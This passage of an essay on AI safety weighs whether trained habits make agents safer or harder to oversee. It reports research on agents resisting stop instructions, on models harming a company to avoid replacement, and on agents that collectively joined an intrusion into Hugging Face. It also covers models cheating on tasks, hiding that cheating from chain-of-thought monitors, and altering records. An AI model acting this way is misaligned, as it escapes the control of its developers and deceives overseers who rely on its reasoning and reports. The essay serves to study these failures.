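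Overlearned task completion seems plausible because of how developers train agents, but researchers still need to run the tests. If it is the cause, developers could train agents on stop instructions that arrive at many different points in a task. If the cause is instead a goal of staying switched on, the same training might only teach the agent when resistance won't work. Until someone finds the cause, the person trying to stop the agent faces the same problem under every explanation in the table.

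### Less reasoning to read

Stored habits may also make a system harder to oversee. Developers often use a second model, called a *monitor*, to read an agent's chain of thought for signs of trouble. When training compiles reasoning into a direct response, the monitor has less to read.

A missing chain of thought doesn't show that the reasoning has gone, however. A robot that turns left without writing anything may be acting from habit, with no reasoning for a monitor to find, or it may have compared the two parcels inside its network, like the model that learned to multiply without written steps. Hidden reasoning is the greater concern for an overseer, because a system that reasons can work out a new response to new circumstances. A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its action, which may mislead the monitor.

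An early joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warned that readable reasoning might not last. People had written or judged nearly all the data used in earlier training, but reinforcement learning that scores only the final result does not specifically reward readable reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because it suggested that they might also struggle to hide things from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but more training after pretraining and longer reasoning reduced it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

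By November, the results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control. It also found that models were better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning when the underlying model had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

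Developers are therefore likely to lose readable reasoning as a side effect of making better models. But a correct answer without written steps could come from a stored response or from hidden reasoning, and these measurements don't show which. Wang and colleagues describe both of their measures as imperfect substitutes for testing whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how training can hide reasoning. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed one small run, separate from its production models, in which the grader could see that reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to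 36.4%.

If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Cheats the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only openly discussed cheating would have recorded a small drop in cheating.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout that run. If practice alone had compiled the cheats into habits that no longer showed up in its reasoning, the mentions should have fallen there too. Google's explanation, that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, therefore fits better, at least in runs this small.

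Golechha and colleagues found a case that looks more like a stored response. Some of their models wrote out an honest attempt to solve the problem and then cheated anyway. This happened more often when training more strongly penalised moving away from the model's original behaviour. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised the cheats and didn't need to reason about them. They compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. But if they are right, the written reasoning played no part in choosing the action, and a monitor could have read all of it without finding the reason for the cheat.

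More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected.

### Can developers retrain a habit?

More training can often remove a habit that training created, as it did in CoinRun when the agent was trained on a few levels with a moved coin. But developers first have to notice the problem and know which feature matters, and their new examples have to cover the settings where the habit appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat training fixed the behaviour in the kind of situation it covered, so someone who tested only chats could easily have mistakenly concluded that the problem was gone.

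Training can restore some readable reasoning too. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. In the simplest terms, someone who reads the reasoning should be able to predict the output better than someone who sees only the request:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

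Here $X$ is the request, $Z$ is the written reasoning, $O$ is the output, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the output. The method doesn't use a monitor in training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful for different reasons. Earlier training had compressed one model's reasoning, and another model had learned to evade a monitor.

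*Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that a training objective can't rule out the model learning to hide things selectively. Reasoning can also be informative without explaining the action. If the robot writes "I will turn left" before every left turn, its text predicts the action perfectly but gives no reason for it. If the turn is a habit, there may be no current reason to report.

Retraining also takes time. Developers might need two weeks to find the cause, retrain the model and test it. In the earlier example, an agent that takes ten wrong actions a day would take 140 in that time. That delay is tolerable for the wasted parcel trips, but the developers would have to stop using the robot that ignores a person on a ladder.

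### Would anyone notice?

Another reply is that a misfiring habit is easy to see because the system isn't trying to conceal it. A robot that keeps fetching a cancelled parcel leaves a record of wasted trips, and it won't switch corridors when an inspector is watching unless training has linked that choice to the inspector's presence. Redwood Research makes a related point about models that seek high scores. Their goals often don't extend beyond the current task, so they have little reason to avoid being caught later. Redwood expects developers to notice such misbehaviour early, but warns that it may never look serious enough to make them more cautious.

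Whether people notice a failure depends on how easily they can check the result, even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. Redwood Research is especially concerned about AI systems that do safety research, where good work is hard to tell from work that only looks good. Research on making AI more capable suffers less because a researcher can run an experiment and see whether the score goes up. A model that seeks high scores might produce poor safety research because it optimizes only for what people will check. But Redwood Research notes that a model without that motive could produce the same poor work because training gave it no useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check.

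A stored habit could make a model's safety reviews misleading in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose graders tended to give high scores to reviews that listed several minor problems and concluded that the system was sound. A model could learn to write reviews in that form. If it later reviewed a system with a major flaw, it might still list only minor problems and conclude that the system was sound. A reader who didn't already know about the flaw would have no reason to suspect the review.

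## The case that stored habits make AI systems safer

A habit doesn't respond to changes in what an outcome is worth, so it is hard to correct, but this can also make it harder to corrupt. Suppose the warehouse robot has a habit of stopping whenever it sees a person on a ladder. A rush order then raises the value of the left-hand parcel from 10 to 1,000. A planner whose reward counts parcels but not injuries won't wait. If the reward gives injuries a small weight, a higher parcel value makes the planner more likely to squeeze past. The robot with the habit still stops, because the parcel's value doesn't affect its response.

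### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Some writers on alignment argue that a system running mostly on stored responses is safer because it stays near behaviour its developers have already seen. With more computation, a planner can depart from its past behaviour without limit, whereas more training mostly makes a system of stored responses fit its examples more closely. If those examples contain little harmful behaviour, further training should make harm rarer. Developers can also choose the examples, while the safety of a pure planner depends entirely on getting the objective right.

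A small calculation shows the force of this. Suppose one in 1,000 of the robot's possible plans goes under the ladder, and that this plan gets the top score because the score ignores people. A stored policy that produces plans at their usual rate picks it 0.1% of the time. A planner that draws $n$ plans and carries out the one with the highest score picks it with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

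which is about 10% for 100 plans and 63% for 1,000. With a score that counted injuries properly, the extra search would make the robot safer instead.

The argument depends on the trained network doing little search of its own. One reason to expect this is that a network performs a fixed number of steps per output, which leaves little room to explore branches and backtrack. But the chess network described earlier did look ahead in some positions, and a chain of thought gives a language model many more steps.

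Recent events also make it hard to believe that trained models stay close to what their developers intended. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI test from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated environment. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour.

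In Brennan and colleagues' own experiments, networks broke a stored rule when the stakes rose beyond the range they had trained on. The small networks were trained to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. Within one set of situations, human judges never rewarded the task, however much was at stake. Networks that learned by reinforcement always followed the rule at the task stakes they had trained on, which went up to 3. When the stakes rose to 6, the same networks broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on how much past experience they had trained on. Networks that had learned to predict which action would earn the reward broke it only 8 or 9% of the time, but giving one of these an extra input that marked where the rule applied raised its rate to 43%. The networks were tiny, but an evaluator who had tested only familiar stakes would have judged the reinforcement-trained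 ones perfectly safe.

### Honesty that doesn't depend on a calculation

A narrower argument concerns particular habits, such as honesty. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people often follow a maxim like "honesty is the best policy" without working out each time whether honesty serves their goals.

A stored habit can protect an agent from its own mistakes. Suppose an agent would gain 1 by lying and lose 50 if caught, and the real chance of getting caught is 5%. The expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the gain, so lying is a bad idea even for a selfish agent. A planner that puts the chance at 1% will calculate an expected loss of only 0.5 and lie. An agent with a firm habit of honesty never uses the estimate, so it stays honest even if the estimate is wrong or someone gives it a clever argument for lying.

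The argument matters most for *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. A schemer's good behaviour must depend on that calculation, since the schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well when an opportunity comes. Carlsmith therefore suggests that scheming may require less reliance on fixed habits than some other ways of behaving well in training. It may also require more goal-directedness than the training task does. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to some changes in its opponents and surroundings, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power.

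Scheming might also make a model perform worse. In Carlsmith's example, a soft-hearted animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity. The advocate will probably do the job worse than a colleague with the same general abilities who loves the work, because compassion interferes. If an AI system's skills and values mix in the same way, training might favour models that care about the task itself. But Carlsmith points out that spies can do good work for governments they despise, and that humans seek power despite acting largely out of habit.

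Some human moral responses seem to ignore consequences. In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that part of the human aversion to harming others works like a model-free value, attaching to the act of hitting or pushing someone regardless of what the act would achieve in a given case. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues had asked volunteers to mime violent acts, such as striking an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew this would hurt nobody, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it. This resembles the result of a devaluation test, since the aversion remained even though the act was harmless. However, the volunteers still swung the hammer, so an aversion doesn't guarantee restraint.

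In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare defended relying on such responses. People in the middle of a situation are short of time and information, and they tend to find excuses for doing what suits them. Hare therefore recommended following trained principles in daily life and using calmer moments to work out which principles are worth having. An AI system's developers could do most of this reflection between training runs, and the deployed model would follow the resulting principles. The model would still need a way to recognise cases that the principles don't fit, which is the problem of arbitration again.

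### Teaching rules or teaching reasons

Developers can train a model to follow firm rules, or teach it reasons from which it can work out what to do. Anthropic combines the two in the document it uses to shape its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify and leave less room for manipulation, but can lead to bad results in situations nobody anticipated. It generally favours judgment, but prefers firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate it. One of its absolute limits is that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

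In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasons for doing so. Anthropic explains this instruction at length but, much as Hare recommended, wants Claude to follow it even when faced with a persuasive argument against it.

A model that follows a firm rule isn't necessarily acting from habit, because it can reason carefully about how the rule applies. Teaching a model reasons also doesn't guarantee that it will reason, since it can learn to recite an explanation that has no effect on its action. Researchers have to vary the reasons to find out whether they affect what the model does.

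In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The explanations affected choices that the conversations had never covered. The first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

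They then tested rules for safe conduct. All models learned the same five rules, either stated alone, split into many more detailed rules, or accompanied by reasons. In the tests, each model managed a company's email, where it discovered that the company might replace it and that it could prevent this by causing harm. The table shows how often models reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action.

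| What the model learned | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| The rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| The rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model could treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a safety rule was meant to prevent, as the news site The Decoder describes. More detailed rules also reduced this problem, so the comparison shows only that a bare rule leaves a reasoning model a lot of freedom in how to interpret it, not that rules are useless. The study didn't include reinforcement learning, which could be a much harder test of the result.

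Anthropic found a similar difference in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical. The test scenarios closely resembled these examples, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

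In the most efficient training data, a user had a difficult ethical problem and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size in which an AI faced the dilemma itself. The content of the advice was essential. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Direct practice on the dilemmas seems to have produced something more like a narrow habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Since then, Anthropic has described simulated deployments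 in which leading models altered records or hid a change to a program.

Training a model on documents that explain good choices doesn't always improve its behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 documents showing AI systems choosing well and giving their reasons for rejecting the alternative. Another copy was trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, the two copies behaved about equally well on average in tests of agents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on the bad examples did better.

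The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues trained the model on documents explaining its own rules, then on demonstrations of the right behaviour, and neither stage worked nearly as well alone. OpenAI used general stories and left out safety training to isolate the stories' effect. Demonstrations may account for much of the benefit. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its traits, then on example conversations, instilled those traits robustly even in unfamiliar settings.

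Training one good value can also disturb others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values and measured the effect on 66 values. They cite earlier work in which training for warmth and empathy made models more sycophantic and more prone to errors. They also trained 64 copies of a model on different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into each conversation to see whether the model would keep violating them. Models resisted better when the network represented their six values in similar ways (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values didn't reliably predict resistance, so a developer can't tell from reading a list of good habits which ones will support each other.

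### How long a trained norm lasts

Later training can weaken a good habit, and Brennan and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how fast. An agent repeatedly meets one situation, such as a request for a document it must never share. People reward it only for refusing. In a *sandbox*, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task, it earns a reward only for sharing. If the agent starts with no leaning either way and counts every past result equally, its probability of sharing after $h$ encounters with people and $n$ in the sandbox is

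$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + h + n}$$

After 100 encounters with people, the agent has about a 1% chance of violating the norm. Another 100 encounters in the sandbox raise this to one half, so a norm takes about as long to reverse as it took to learn. But the first violation will more likely than not come within 12 sandbox encounters. With 1,000 encounters of each kind, it will more likely than not come within 37, or within 4 per copy if the developer runs 100 copies of the agent.

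An agent that forgets loses most of this protection and needs regular reminders. If each result moves its probability a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, 7 sandbox encounters will reverse the norm, however long the agent spent with people.

A developer can make the norm firmer by giving the agent a built-in leaning, as if it had already seen many refusals rewarded. The strongest possible leaning is an absolute prohibition, which no experience can change. The table covers 139 further encounters with people. The middle column counts violations by one copy if the rule is right. The last column is for 100 copies when people want the document shared 5% of the time.

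| Built-in leaning towards refusal | Expected violations if the rule is right | Chance of survival if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As if from 1 earlier refusal, balanced by 1 case of sharing | 4.5 | 92% |
| As if from 10,000 earlier refusals and 1 case of sharing | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Absolute prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The strong leaning is nearly as good as a prohibition when the rule is right, and as bad as a prohibition when the rule is wrong. If a single violation would end the deployment, only the prohibition is completely safe. 100 copies with the strong leaning have only a 25% chance of getting through the 139 encounters without a violation.

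The last column looks bad because the model eliminates every copy that fails to do what people reward. Real developers don't discard an AI system for refusing one reasonable request. In an extension where copies that refuse can survive, constant refusal can be the best policy even if it is occasionally wrong. The agent can then follow a strict rule until the evidence against that rule passes a threshold. This is less rigid than a permanent prohibition, but someone who controls the agent's training could still supply false evidence.

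### When planning overrules a habit

A good habit gives little protection if the agent can plan its way around it. Healthy adults can usually override a practised response when they have a second or two to think, and a language model may have far longer. Redwood Research's essay *How training-gamers might function (and win)* makes a related point about *training-gamers*, models that aim to score well in training, whether for the score itself or for some later purpose. Such a model can have many habits, following them where they usually work and reasoning explicitly where they seem likely to fail. It then keeps most of the speed of habit without giving up its goal.

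This weakens the argument from Carlsmith's schemer. A schemer's good conduct has to depend on a calculation, but the schemer doesn't need to repeat it each time. It could decide once that honesty serves its goals during training, act honestly out of habit for months, and reconsider only when something important changes. An observer would see the same quick, unreflective honesty in a schemer as in a model that isn't scheming. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded, which shows how conditional a model's honesty can be.

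People who debate *wrapper-minds*, agents whose entire thinking serves one fixed goal, disagree about whether a single goal will come to control an agent's habits. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that quick habits can work as well as explicit reasoning in a narrow environment, but argues that in a sufficiently varied one, an agent could not store enough habits to cover every case. Training would then have to build something that generates new habits as needed and can suppress or edit old ones when they stop serving the training objective.

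In the discussion of the essay, a critic agrees that capable agents need to adapt to new situations but doubts that this requires a single overarching goal. A habit could trigger planning, for example when the agent notices unfamiliar surroundings, and the agent would then store the new response and carry on as before. The critic also points out that an agent with a quite different goal could score just as well in training by pretending, so selecting for high scores can't determine which goal takes control. The essay's defender replies that training would build the generator only if it served the training objective, at least roughly and at first.

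The critic seems right that varied training doesn't settle what the agent will want. But both sides expect a capable agent to create new responses for itself, which already undermines the hope that it will stay within its original habits. Safety depends on whether a habit such as honesty also restrains the agent's planning, so that the agent rejects dishonest plans as it makes them. If the habit acts only on the final response, the agent can look for a plan that gets around it.

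### Where a firm habit still helps

Even a habit that planning can't override may fit a new case badly. Suppose developers train the robot never to enter a corridor while a person is working there. Someone falls from the ladder, and the robot, which is carrying the first-aid kit, waits outside. A planner that understood the purpose of the rule would go in. Bad habits can persist too. If training rewards cheating before anyone notices, the cheating may become as stable as the honesty developers wanted, and later training may not fully undo it, as with the early goals of Brown and Young's agents.

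A system is therefore not safe just because it runs mostly on stored responses. It can behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations, may plan more than it appears to, and may have stored the wrong response. But for a few actions whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse, a firm refusal that ignores the benefits is safer than deciding afresh each time, provided the developers are right about the rule, the model can recognise when it applies, and refusing does little harm. Teaching the model the reasons for the rule should help it recognise such cases. Most other conduct is better left to judgment.

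Developers can check whether a model has such a refusal by holding the potential harm constant while raising the reward for the task, as Brennan and colleagues suggest. For the robot, an evaluator could leave a dummy on the ladder and raise the value of the parcel from 10 to 10,000, well beyond anything in training. If the robot drives on more often as the value rises, it is weighing the person against the parcel. If it always stops, the evaluator should repeat the test with more time to plan, because a robot that refuses when it has half a second to plan may not refuse when it has an hour.
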